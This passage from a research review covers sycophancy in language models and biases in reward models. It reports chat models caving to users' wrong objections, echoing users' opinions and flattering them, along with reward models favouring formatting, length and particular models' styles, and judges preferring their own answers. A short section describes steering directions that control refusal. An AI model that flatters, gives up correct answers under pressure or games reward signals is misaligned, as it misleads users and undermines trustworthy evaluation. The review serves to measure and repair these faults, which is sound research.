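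A developer might still accept some loss of help. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on MMLU, the projection lowered the cave rate by 13.8 points and the help rate by 45.4. This is worthwhile only if, among questions where just one of the model and the user starts out right, the model is right more than 3.3 times as often as the user. Suppose the model is right on 80% of questions, regardless of whether the user is right. The projection then gains about one correct ranking per hundred questions if users are right half the time, but loses about one if they are right 60% of the time.

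Removing the whole bonus is not always right either. Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, the quality margin equals the log-odds that the favoured answer is correct. If a user is right 70% of the time, independently of the model's own evidence, their suggestion should add ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to the score of the answer they propose. A reward model with this bonus would choose the correct answer as often as possible, but it would still switch to a user's wrong answer whenever its margin in favour of the correct one was below 0.85. The correct bonus is zero for a user who is right half the time.

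Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for judging a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer proves correct. In their experiments on chat models, interventions that reduced deference to users also made the models less willing to follow reliable sources, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.90 between the two reductions. They call for evaluations that measure both deference to users and willingness to follow reliable sources. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in training, with separate reward terms for resisting social pressure and for responding to evidence.

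Even a reward model that met this standard might not produce a chat model free of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested three open model families at each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. On all three benchmarks, the checkpoints from just before preference training had at least 92% of the sycophancy score of those from just after it.

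## Sycophancy in chat models

Much of a chat model's sycophancy predates preference training, so repairing the reward model may not remove it. Researchers have therefore looked for sycophancy directions in the chat models. Some report a small set of components or features that controls the behaviour, while others report several separate directions. Others found no direction they could use, or none that affected only sycophancy. These results conflict largely because the studies count different behaviours as sycophancy, read activations at different points in the conversation, and only sometimes check whether the model still agrees with users who are right.

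### Caving, echoing and flattery

A model can give up a correct answer when the user objects (caving), side with the user's stated opinion (echoing), or praise the user excessively (flattery). These behaviours don't always change together. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of training stages, the chat model Tülu 3's rate of caving fell from 50.9% to 45.7% over the stages that followed instruction tuning, while its rate of echoing rose from 84.8% to 93.5%. Flattery doesn't require a change of position. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work.

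One apparent success at controlling sycophancy mainly concerns flattery. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite neutral answers in steps, making them progressively more sycophantic and, separately, progressively less so. They decomposed layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They kept the features whose average activation never fell as the answers became more extreme.

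Setting these features to zero gave a score of 0.33 on ELEPHANT, a benchmark for emotional validation, indirectness and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing, where lower is better. A single steering vector scored 0.43. However, 0.33 was the best of ten versions of the method, and a plain instruction in the system prompt scored the same. The features' combined activation had a rank correlation of 0.75 with ratings of overt flattery, but only 0.03 with either conformity to the user's beliefs or failure to correct false assumptions. The last two correlations were no better than those for random sets of features, so the result provides little evidence about caving to users or echoing their views.

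A difference-of-means direction often works for echoing. Yang and colleagues computed one from 450 opinion questions, using pairs that differed only in the letter of the chosen answer, and used it to steer all three of their model families. Other directions may also steer echoing. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) compared such a direction with ready-made vectors for playing a sceptic, a judge or a devil's advocate. They added each vector at a middle layer of Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B and asked philosophical questions on which the user had stated an opinion.

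On average, the three role vectors reduced the models' preference for the agreeing answer 68% as much as the sycophancy direction did in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. Yet no role vector had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.17 with the sycophancy direction, so projecting out that direction would leave over 98% of each role vector's length.

In Qwen, random vectors of the same length also reduced echoing, so part of the role vectors' effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. The role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the average for random vectors, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma.

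### Detecting a capitulation and predicting one

Studies disagree about whether a linear classifier can detect caving. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, then had the user doubt the answer. They trained classifiers on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. At layer 15 of Gemma, a classifier distinguished capitulations from answers that held firm with 99.6% accuracy. Aamir and Bin Adil, who used controls to expose a false direction, reached AUCs of only 0.582 and 0.548 in their two models.

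These results may be compatible, because the classifiers probably had different tasks. Genadi and colleagues' examples are complete conversations in which the second answer either retracts or keeps the first. A classifier given such a conversation only has to recognise a retraction, which often opens with an apology. Aamir and Bin Adil used the activation just before the second answer, so their classifier had to predict what the model would do.

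Two other studies fit this explanation. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) used activations from the end of the reply and obtained AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) used activations from before the reply and predicted agreement on new topics with an AUC of 0.81.

| Study | When the classifier reads the activation | What it compares | Result |
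|---|---|---|---|
| Genadi and colleagues | Probably after the second answer | Conversations with and without a capitulation | 99.6% accuracy at best |
| Baez and colleagues | End of the reply | Replies that give in and replies that don't | AUC 0.91–0.98 |
| Buchan | Before the reply | Agreement and disagreement across topics | AUC 0.81 |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Before the reply | Giving in and holding firm on the same question | AUC 0.55–0.58 |

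Buchan's task is easier than Aamir and Bin Adil's because it compares different statements. A model usually agrees that the Earth is round and disagrees that it is flat, so a classifier can predict many replies from the plausibility of the statement. Comparing conversations about the same question prevents this.

Aamir and Bin Adil's method could also have averaged several weak directions into one. They combined four kinds of objection, and the two models responded to them differently. A simple "Are you sure?" made Qwen2.5-1.5B switch to a wrong answer in 49.7% of cases, compared with 37.7% for an appeal to the user's feelings. In Llama-3.2-1B, the simple question caused a switch in 37.8% of cases and the appeal to feelings in 52.4%. If a model processes these objections in different ways, a direction averaged over all of them may not predict its response to any of them well. Both models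 are small, so a clearer direction might also appear in larger ones.

### Why steering may work better in attention heads

Genadi and colleagues found that high classifier accuracy did not predict where steering would work. They used each classifier's weights as a steering direction and compared steering in the residual stream with steering in two components that write to it: multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately, and attention heads, which move information between tokens. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the user objected.

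| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| MLP | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions. If that was its size, steering the heads reduced Llama's capitulations from 44 of 85 correct answers to 21 of 84, a large improvement even compared with the random directions. Gemma's would have fallen only from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

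The accuracies before and after the objection also show how often the models corrected a wrong first answer. Steering the heads hardly changed this in Llama, which corrected 20 of 79 wrong answers without steering and 18 of 80 with it. In Gemma, corrections rose from 19 of 78 to 29 of 74. Steering therefore seems to have made Llama much less likely to abandon correct answers without making it much less likely to correct wrong ones. This is encouraging because, in the reward models, caving and accepting help usually fell together. But the user in this test expresses doubt without proposing an answer, so the test does not show whether the model would accept a correct suggestion.

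Genadi and colleagues found that the selected heads attend mainly to the user's objection and to the model's own conciliatory phrases. They suggest that steering these heads interrupts the flow of information from the objection to the new answer. The comparison may favour the heads, though, because the researchers could combine many heads and tune how many they used. They also used logistic regression to find their residual-stream directions, which can give a different direction from the difference of means. The weak residual-stream results therefore do not rule out a useful direction there.

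Steering the heads helped unevenly on other questions. It lowered Llama's rate of caving on MMLU from 63.9% to 58.8%, but a system prompt lowered it to 58.3%. On ARC, a set of science questions, steering lowered the rate from 53.4% to 46.7%, and the prompt lowered it to 49.6%.

Genadi and colleagues also tried steering with the final-layer weights of a small neural network. In Gemma, this worked worse than steering with a linear classifier. But those weights apply to the network's hidden units, not to the chat model's activations, so the poor result is weak evidence against a nonlinear encoding of sycophancy.

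### One direction or several

Giving in on facts and adopting a user's opinion may share a direction in one model and have separate directions in another. Baez and colleagues studied conversations in which a model corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on a matter of opinion, and the user then objected. They compared the replies that gave in with those that did not.

| Measure | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
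|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the factual and opinion directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| AUC of the factual classifier on facts / opinions | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| AUC of the opinion classifier on opinions / facts | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |

A classifier trained on conversations about both facts and opinions reached an AUC of 0.92 on each kind in Llama. One direction can therefore detect two behaviours even when their own directions are nearly perpendicular, but erasing both is harder. If the two mean differences are equally long, projecting out their average leaves about 75% of each one's length in Llama, compared with 28% in Gemma. The remainders for facts and opinions point in opposite directions, so they average to zero across both kinds of conversation even though each kind still contains the feature.

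Steering Llama with two separate vectors worked somewhat better than steering with one combined vector. The lowest usable rate of giving in fell from 11% to 9% for facts and from 14% to 7% for opinions. Baez and colleagues did not test whether the models still accepted justified corrections.

Sycophancy can also be divided by apparent motive. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave Gemma-2-9B system prompts that made it agree as if out of warmth, a desire for approval, or a wish to avoid conflict. For each of 948 situations, they subtracted the activation under a neutral prompt from the activation under each of these prompts. All three kinds of agreement shared a dominant direction and differed along weaker ones. From layer 14 onwards, a linear classifier identified the motive perfectly.

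The classifier could have reached that accuracy by recognising the system prompt rather than the motive, because each motive had its own prompt. When only the situations suggested the motive, accuracy at layer 18 was still 96.7%, but the classifier may also have relied on how the situations were worded.

Jain and colleagues' interventions are more relevant to erasure. Adding the eight main directions for a motive to a neutral run recovered 98% of the behavioural shift for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the directions had less than 7% of the effect of setting the whole layer to zero. Directions that are enough to induce a behaviour may therefore not be necessary for it. However, the test could understate the effect of removal. It edited only the last token at one layer, so later layers could restore the information from other tokens. Zeroing a whole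 layer is also so destructive that 7% of its effect could still matter.

An earlier paper, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025), proposes describing sycophancy as a combination of directions for personality traits. In four small Llama and Qwen models, the sycophancy direction was most similar to the one for extraversion. The paper compares only the angles between directions, so the similarity may reflect a shared enthusiastic style. It does not yet test whether changing the traits would change sycophancy.

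### Whether steering spares correct agreement

A direction that a classifier can use may have no effect on the model's behaviour. Changing a direction that does affect sycophancy may also alter wanted behaviour. Two studies directly tested whether directions were specific to sycophancy and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguished sycophantic agreement with false claims, genuine agreement with true claims, and praise. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model could answer correctly by itself. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

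The three behaviours also responded separately to steering. The table gives the average change across layers when Vennemeyer and colleagues steered along the direction for sycophantic agreement.

| Model | Change in sycophantic agreement (points) | Largest change in another behaviour (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 0.6 |

The models already answered the questions in these tests correctly, so steering mostly increased sycophantic agreement from near zero. The tests provide weaker evidence about whether steering can reduce sycophancy where it is common. On harder questions from TruthfulQA, where Qwen3-30B initially agreed with 49.8% of false claims, the target behaviour still changed 4.5 times as much as any other. But the model correctly agreed with users in only 6.2% of cases, so steering could not have reduced genuine agreement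 by much.

Buchan instead used the difference between agreement and disagreement in general. For each of 25 topics, the user took one side in some conversations and the opposite side in others. Llama-3-8B agreed with both sides on seven topics, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Subtracting the agreement direction at layer 8 cut agreement on these topics by 89%. It also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%.

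The different contrasts could explain the different conclusions. Suppose that agreeing with the user shifts the activation by $a$, that being correct shifts it by $c$, and that these shifts are perpendicular. If each kind of agreement is compared with equal numbers of the other three combinations of agreement and correctness, the directions are proportional to

$$d_{\text{syc}} = a-c, \qquad d_{\text{gen}} = a+c.$$

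Their cosine is

$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert c\rVert^2}.$$

The cosine similarity between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement would fall from 0.99 to 0.07 if the shift for correctness grew from 7% to 93% of the length of the shift for agreement. A general agreement feature and a correctness feature that becomes clearer in later layers would therefore produce Vennemeyer and colleagues' main geometric result without separate mechanisms for the two kinds of agreement.

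The two features can also explain the selective steering. Suppose both shifts have length one, and steering changes the preference between two replies in proportion to its dot product with the difference between their features. When the user is wrong, agreeing differs from giving the correct answer by $a-c$. When the user is right, agreeing differs from giving a wrong answer by $a+c$. Subtracting $a$ lowers the preference for agreement by 1 in both cases, as an unspecific direction would. Subtracting $a-c$ lowers it by 2 when the user is wrong and leaves it unchanged when the user is right.

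This selectivity depends on the model's own answer being correct. If that answer is wrong, $c$ will favour it, and subtracting $a-c$ will make the model less likely to accept a correction, as the hypothetical probe penalty did in a reward model. Vennemeyer and colleagues' main tests could not reveal this problem because they excluded questions the model could not answer correctly.

It is less clear why Buchan's steering affected opinions so much more than facts. Buchan found that the two kinds of agreement occupied distinct subspaces at layer 8, but the steering direction overlapped with both about equally. Buchan suggests that the difference may arise as the model generates its reply, or in attention heads whose signals the residual stream mixes.

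A simpler possibility is that the model prefers to agree by a much wider margin on facts than on opinions. Buchan argues that differences in the starting rates cannot explain the result, because both were above 90%, but rates close to 100% can be similar even when the margins are very different. If the log-odds of "yes" are 3 for an opinion and 8 for a fact, the model agrees 95% and 99.97% of the time. Lowering both log-odds by 5 reduces these rates to 12% and 95%. Measuring the log-odds would show whether margins explain the result.

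Steering also did more damage when there was less sycophancy to remove. With a neutral prompt instead of the original casual one, Llama-3-8B agreed with users on the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time. Half-strength steering then cut its agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3% under the casual prompt. A developer who applied the same vector to every conversation could therefore do the most harm in conversations that needed no correction.

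### What later work found about refusal

Refusal seemed simpler. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediated refusal across 13 chat models, a result that Buchan contrasts with sycophancy. But *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more than one direction can control refusal. It identified cones (all combinations of a set of vectors with non-negative weights) of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, and the directions sampled from these cones all controlled refusal.

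*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions were geometrically distinct, but steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Removing directions left several components in place. Refusal therefore has a shared component that one direction can influence, along with features specific to particular kinds of request. The three motives for agreement in Gemma-2-9B similarly share a main direction and have weaker distinct ones.

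### Which behaviour each result covers

The findings about sycophancy conflict less when sorted by behaviour. Few of the experiments measured how the same intervention affected justified agreement.

| Behaviour | Evidence | What happened to justified agreement or correction |
|---|---|---|
| Caving over facts | Genadi and colleagues: steering heads clearly helped Llama-3.2-3B | Self-correction after an objection hardly changed |
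| Caving over facts | Aamir and Bin Adil: no direction passed their test in two small models | They tested no intervention |
| Caving over facts and opinions | Baez and colleagues: one shared direction in Gemma, two in Llama | Not measured |
| Echoing opinions | Kelkar and colleagues: several nearly perpendicular vectors reduced it | Qwen kept all 16 factual answers correct with the sceptic or judge vector |
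| Agreement with opinions and facts | Buchan: one direction reduced both | Agreement with true statements fell by 14% |
| Agreement with false claims | Vennemeyer and colleagues: steering was selective when the model knew the answer | Little change |
| Flattery | Bohacek and colleagues: a set of features reduced social sycophancy | Not measured |

To separate the remaining explanations, researchers would have to test these directions in the same model on the same conversations. The conversations should include some users who are right and some who are wrong, on questions the model can answer by itself and questions it cannot. If sycophantic agreement has its own mechanism, removing its direction should reduce caving to wrong users without making the model less likely to accept correct suggestions, even on questions it would otherwise get wrong. If the direction only combines agreement with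 the model's belief about the answer, removing it should reduce both on those questions.

Researchers could use the same conversations to test whether the location of the edit matters. They would need to edit the residual stream and attention heads with the same kind of direction and equal strength, then measure both the log-odds of agreement and the replies. If editing the heads still reduced caving with less loss of justified agreement, the residual stream would be the wrong place to intervene. To test whether sycophancy has one direction or several, researchers could remove the direction for caving and measure echoing and flattery in the model's replies.

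## Formatting and the writing style of particular models

A program can measure formatting by counting bold text, list items, paragraph breaks or exclamation marks, without knowing whether the response is right. A language model also has a recognisable writing style that these counts miss. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of four chat models had written a response. It was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers told the models to write without markup, it was still right 91.4% of the time.

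Two recent papers tested fixes for reward model biases involving countable formatting marks. There is much less evidence about the writing style of particular models, and nobody seems to have tried erasing it from a reward model.

### Holding selected neurons constant

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) describe a repair called CIRM that targets five features of a response: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers, and the share of its words that also appear in the prompt. They ran 500 examples from RewardBench through a reward model and recorded the activation of every neuron (a single number computed inside a layer) at the last token. For each feature, they selected the k neurons whose activations had the highest rank correlation with it and the k with the lowest. When the model scores a new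 response, CIRM replaces these neurons' activations with their medians over the 500 examples.

The aim is to compare two responses as if they had the same formatting. This works only if the selected neurons encode formatting and little else, which a correlation can't establish. If the better responses among the 500 also used more bold text, a neuron that tracks quality would correlate with bold text too.

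Shinoda and colleagues tested GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters built on Gemma 2, and FsfairX, a larger one built on Llama 3. A search over values of k selected 21,500 neurons in GRM (1.7% of the total) and 1,900 in FsfairX (0.085%). The method requires no retraining, and overwriting a small fraction of activations with stored constants should add almost no computation to scoring.

The effects on formatting were small. On RewardBench pairs where the better response had fewer exclamation marks, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.2% in FsfairX and stayed at 85.6% in GRM. Where the better response had fewer paragraph breaks, accuracy fell by about one point in both models. Where it had less bold text, accuracy did not change, but the reported values of 100% and 66.7% suggest there may have been only three such pairs.

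Shinoda and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts. Among pairs that differed in their number of exclamation marks, the response GRM picked as best had more of them 67.6% of the time before the repair and 61.9% after it. The share fell from 55.9% to 52.1% for paragraph breaks, but only from 65.3% to 65.0% for bold text. In FsfairX, all three shares rose slightly.

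Chat models trained on the repaired choices did better in most comparisons. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 41.9% with GRM's repaired choices and 37.5% with its original ones. With FsfairX, the rates were 39.5% and 37.8%. Less formatting is unlikely to explain the FsfairX gain, since its repaired choices were slightly more formatted than the originals. Gemma 2 used an average of 14.8 bold markers per response before training, 21.2 after training on GRM's original choices, and 20.1 after training on the repaired ones.

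CIRM does not show how many directions formatting occupies. For paragraph breaks, the search selected 10,000 neurons in GRM and 200 in FsfairX, but a single direction can involve thousands of neurons. The search also chose the number of neurons to maximise accuracy, not to find the smallest set that carries the feature.

### Suppressing features found by a sparse autoencoder

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, looked for formatting with sparse autoencoders, which Bohacek and colleagues used to find features of flattery in a chat model. The encoder computes a strength $f_j(h)$ for each feature in the dictionary, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions $d_j$:

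$$\hat h = b + \sum_j f_j(h)\,d_j.$$

Training keeps $\hat h$ close to the original activation $h$ while limiting how many features are active. The autoencoders used here have 131,072 features per layer, of which about 34 to 50 were active at a time in the layers that mattered. Other researchers had already trained these autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, the base model for the study's six main reward models.

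To find the formatting features, Sun, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and then strip out the formatting without changing the words. They favoured features that were much more active on the Markdown version, by a similar amount in each pair. They kept the top ten across the first ten layers, and SteerRM sets these to zero whenever the reward model scores a response.

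Projecting out ten directions would change every activation with a component along any of them, while SteerRM subtracts $f_j(h)\,d_j$ only where the encoder detects the feature, for instance at a bold marker. SteerRM also replaces the activation with its reconstruction, which discards the part the autoencoder failed to capture, $h - \hat h$. Reconstruction alone shifted rewards by about 0.65 to 1.14 points in these layers. A control that reconstructed the activations without suppressing any features would show how much of SteerRM's effect comes from reconstruction.

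Both papers used RM-Bench, which pairs a correct response with a subtly wrong one and varies the style of each. The correct response has the richer style on the Easy split, the wrong one has it on the Hard split, and the styles match on the Normal split. A reward model unaffected by style would be about equally accurate on all three splits. The table also includes results that Shinoda and colleagues obtained with Huang and colleagues' length calibration, described earlier.

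| Repair | Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRM | GRM | 86.7 → 86.2 | 71.5 → 71.9 | 45.7 → 47.6 |
| CIRM | FsfairX | 88.4 → 89.0 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 49.8 → 49.0 |
| SteerRM | Average of six Llama models | 88.1 → 83.0 | 74.2 → 73.1 | 46.2 → 53.5 |
| SteerRM | Another GRM model, on Gemma 2 | 87.6 → 83.3 | 68.2 → 68.1 | 39.1 → 44.8 |
| Length calibration | GRM | 86.7 → 69.5 | 71.5 → 70.2 | 45.7 → 67.0 |
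| Length calibration | FsfairX | 88.4 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 | 49.8 → 80.1 |

SteerRM raised Hard accuracy in all six Llama models, by 3.4 to 10.3 points. The drop in Easy accuracy is mostly expected from a successful repair, because formatting no longer helps the correct response. Normal accuracy also fell slightly in all six models, which is a real loss. Finding the features took a few minutes on four GPUs, and suppressing them adds 10–15% overhead to scoring.

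On average, SteerRM closed about 30% of the gap between Easy and Hard. Length may explain much of the rest. Calibrating for length alone almost eliminated the gap in GRM and reversed it in FsfairX, so RM-Bench's richer styles must differ considerably in length as well as markup. The two responses in each SteerRM training pair have the same words, so the pairs can't reveal features for length.

One feature responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text, another to headings and code blocks, and another to separators in code comments. Suppressing more features, up to 50, brought the three accuracies closer together in one Skywork model, and their average was highest at 30 features. So in these early layers, formatting looks like a modest set of features rather than a single direction. Shinoda and colleagues, who searched every layer, also found most of their formatting neurons in the early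 ones.

Some of these features probably also carry useful information. Sun, Yu and colleagues took the ten features they had found in the Skywork model and suppressed them in five other reward models. In the Tülu 3 model, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Normal accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4% and Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%. Average accuracy fell in four of the five models. A developer should therefore identify the features separately for each reward model, using enough pairs. In the Skywork model, features chosen from 100 pairs raised Hard accuracy by only 1.4 points, compared with 9.2 points for features chosen from 500.

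### Why the failed comparison does not rule out projection

Sun, Yu and colleagues conclude that removing formatting bias requires sparse decomposition, because a simpler method failed badly. At each target layer $\ell$, that method subtracts the average difference $d_\ell$ between Markdown and plain activations from every activation. It lowered average accuracy over the six models from 69.5% to 51.5% and reversed the preference for formatting in two of them. The Skywork model's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on the Easy split and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on the Hard split.

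But subtracting a fixed vector is steering, not null-space projection. Just before a linear head, it would shift every score by the same amount and leave the rankings unchanged. In earlier layers, it can give plain responses activations that later layers rarely receive. Subtracting at several layers may also remove much of the same difference more than once, since each layer passes its activations to the next.

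The experiment therefore doesn't show whether projection would work. Several early features could still affect the last layer along a common direction, and neither paper tested this by projecting out a difference of means just before the reward head. The closest evidence is from *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which edited the heads of five reward models along one direction per test set. This raised average accuracy on hard RM-Bench pairs from 52.5% to 58.7%, but the edited attribute was not necessarily formatting.

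### Measuring the style of a particular model

Fein and colleagues measure a model's manner by how predictable that model finds a response. For a language model $m$, they add up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens and divide by its length in bytes:

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)} \sum_t \log P_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

They divide by bytes because models split text into tokens differently. A bland response is predictable for every model, so they subtract the median of the same quantity over a panel of other models:

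$$\Delta s_m(x, y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \ne m}\, s_p(y \mid x).$$

Suppose a response scores −0.40 under one model and the panel's median is −0.45. The difference is +0.05, so the response is more typical of that model than of the others. Fein and colleagues then compute the rank correlation between this difference and the reward.

They used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and 2,400 prompts from real users. Each prompt came with a preferred and a rejected response, giving 4,800 scored responses. The responses came from a collection written by 24 models. The table shows the average absolute value of the ten correlations, along with four of the individual correlations. The individual correlations have margins of error of 0.02 to 0.03.

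| Reward model | Mean absolute correlation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.23 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |

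The correlations are typically weak. Squaring a correlation gives a rough estimate of the share of variance in reward ranks associated with style, which is about 1% for a correlation of 0.1 and 14% for the largest, 0.37. The correlations remained significant when Fein and colleagues changed the panel, the normalisation or the type of correlation.

Fein and colleagues warn that a reward model may favour the style of its own base model, but their correlations give this little support. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, built on Qwen3-0.6B, has a correlation of −0.05 with that model's style, the lowest of the five reward models. The two reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B have an average correlation of 0.15 with its style, close to the 0.135 average for the two built on Qwen.

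### How much of the correlation is quality

A reward model should give higher scores to the style of a model that writes better answers. All five reward models favour responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B, which could mean that those responses are better. If style and reward were related only through quality, and linearly, their correlation would be the product of each one's correlation with quality. Even moderate correlations of 0.4 and 0.6 would give 0.24, close to the correlation found for most of the reward models.

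DeBERTa's results provide some support for this reading. It performs close to chance on RewardBench2 and is the only one of the five reward models that clearly favours responses typical of Llama-2-7B, an old and comparatively weak model. The three Skywork models, which are much more accurate, score such responses lower.

Quality alone can't easily explain the whole pattern, though. If it did, any two reward models' correlations with the ten styles would be proportional. AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B have similar correlations with Qwen2.5-7B's style (0.27 and 0.25) but very different ones with Llama-2-7B's (0.01 and −0.21), and their correlations with Gemma-2-9B's style differ in sign. The two share a base model and scored the same responses, so the difference probably comes from their training. They may weigh aspects of quality differently, or at least one of them may respond to style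 itself.

Differences between prompts could also produce the correlation, as they can for length, because Fein and colleagues pool all 4,800 responses. If Qwen2.5-7B predicts code unusually well and a reward model gives higher scores on coding prompts, then how well Qwen predicts a response will correlate with its reward, even if style never affects the choice between two answers. Each prompt has two responses, so a better test would be to correlate the difference in style with the difference in reward, separately for pairs of similar quality.

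*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, compares how different reward models rank eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Because the reward models all rank the same answers, differences in answer quality cancel out. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or a close relative, slightly but significantly higher than other reward models did. The difference remained when the researchers compared only reward models with the same training data.

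Research on chat models used as judges also suggests that their preferences reflect both quality and bias. According to *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), judges respond more strongly than people do to how predictable they find a text, whether or not they wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) shows that much apparent self-preference comes from judges being unsure which answer is better. Adjusting for this cut measured self-preference by an average of 99% on a set of mathematics problems, but 7 of 11 models still significantly favoured their own answers on MMLU. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that stronger models are wrong less often, but favour their own answers more when they are wrong.

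### Whether a projection could remove model style

Fein and colleagues write that a simple global repair such as a linear probe "cannot work" for style, because the signal is entangled with content and has several nonlinear sources that depend on the prompt. Their tables of reward scores after projection cover length, position, hedging, stated confidence and agreement with the user, but not style. They projected out a style direction only in the classifier test described earlier, and they do not specify which two classes that classifier separated.

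For a linear head, the strong version of the claim is wrong. Let $c$ be the covariance between the last layer's activation $h$ and $\Delta s_m$, and let $P$ be the projection that removes $c$. The repaired score then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w \cdot Ph,\ \Delta s_m) = w^\top P c = 0.$$

Projecting out this direction removes all linear correlation between reward and one model's style on the data used to find the direction. Projecting out at most ten directions would do the same for all ten models. The rank correlation that Fein and colleagues report might not fall to zero, but it should shrink if the relationship is roughly linear.

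Their worry about prompts is still reasonable, because a projection can leave effects that raise scores on some prompts and lower them on others, and it could also remove part of the model's assessment of quality. A developer could check for these problems by estimating $c$ from differences between responses to the same prompt, projecting it out, and measuring the within-prompt correlation and the accuracy on new prompts. The existing 4,800 responses would be enough for a first attempt.

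The closest experiment so far used a chat model as a judge. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct choose between its own summaries of news articles and GPT-3.5's. Three other models voted on which summary was better, which let the researchers separate justified from unjustified self-preference. They then steered the judge with vectors computed from the difference in average activations between biased and unbiased choices.

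The vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified choices, but also 87–93% of the justified ones. They reversed only 20–23% of the choices where the judge had correctly preferred GPT-3.5's summary. Barzdukas and colleagues take this instability as evidence that self-preference has several directions or a nonlinear encoding. A simpler explanation is that each vector pushed the judge towards the other model's summary, regardless of which was better. That would reverse both kinds of self-preference and leave most choices of the other summary unchanged. Erasing agreement similarly reduced both caving and accepting help. Fine-tuning was more selective, reversing 49% of the unjustified choices and 11% of the justified ones.

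## Repairs for biases that one direction cannot remove

The right repair depends on why the projection failed. If the bias takes several forms, removing several directions may be enough. If the direction also carries a wanted signal, the edit has to use labels for that signal too. Some biases may require a new reward model.

### Removing several directions at once

Using more than one direction helps when a feature looks different on different kinds of prompt, or when a developer wants to remove several biases together. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) removed several biases together by editing the reward heads of eight models.

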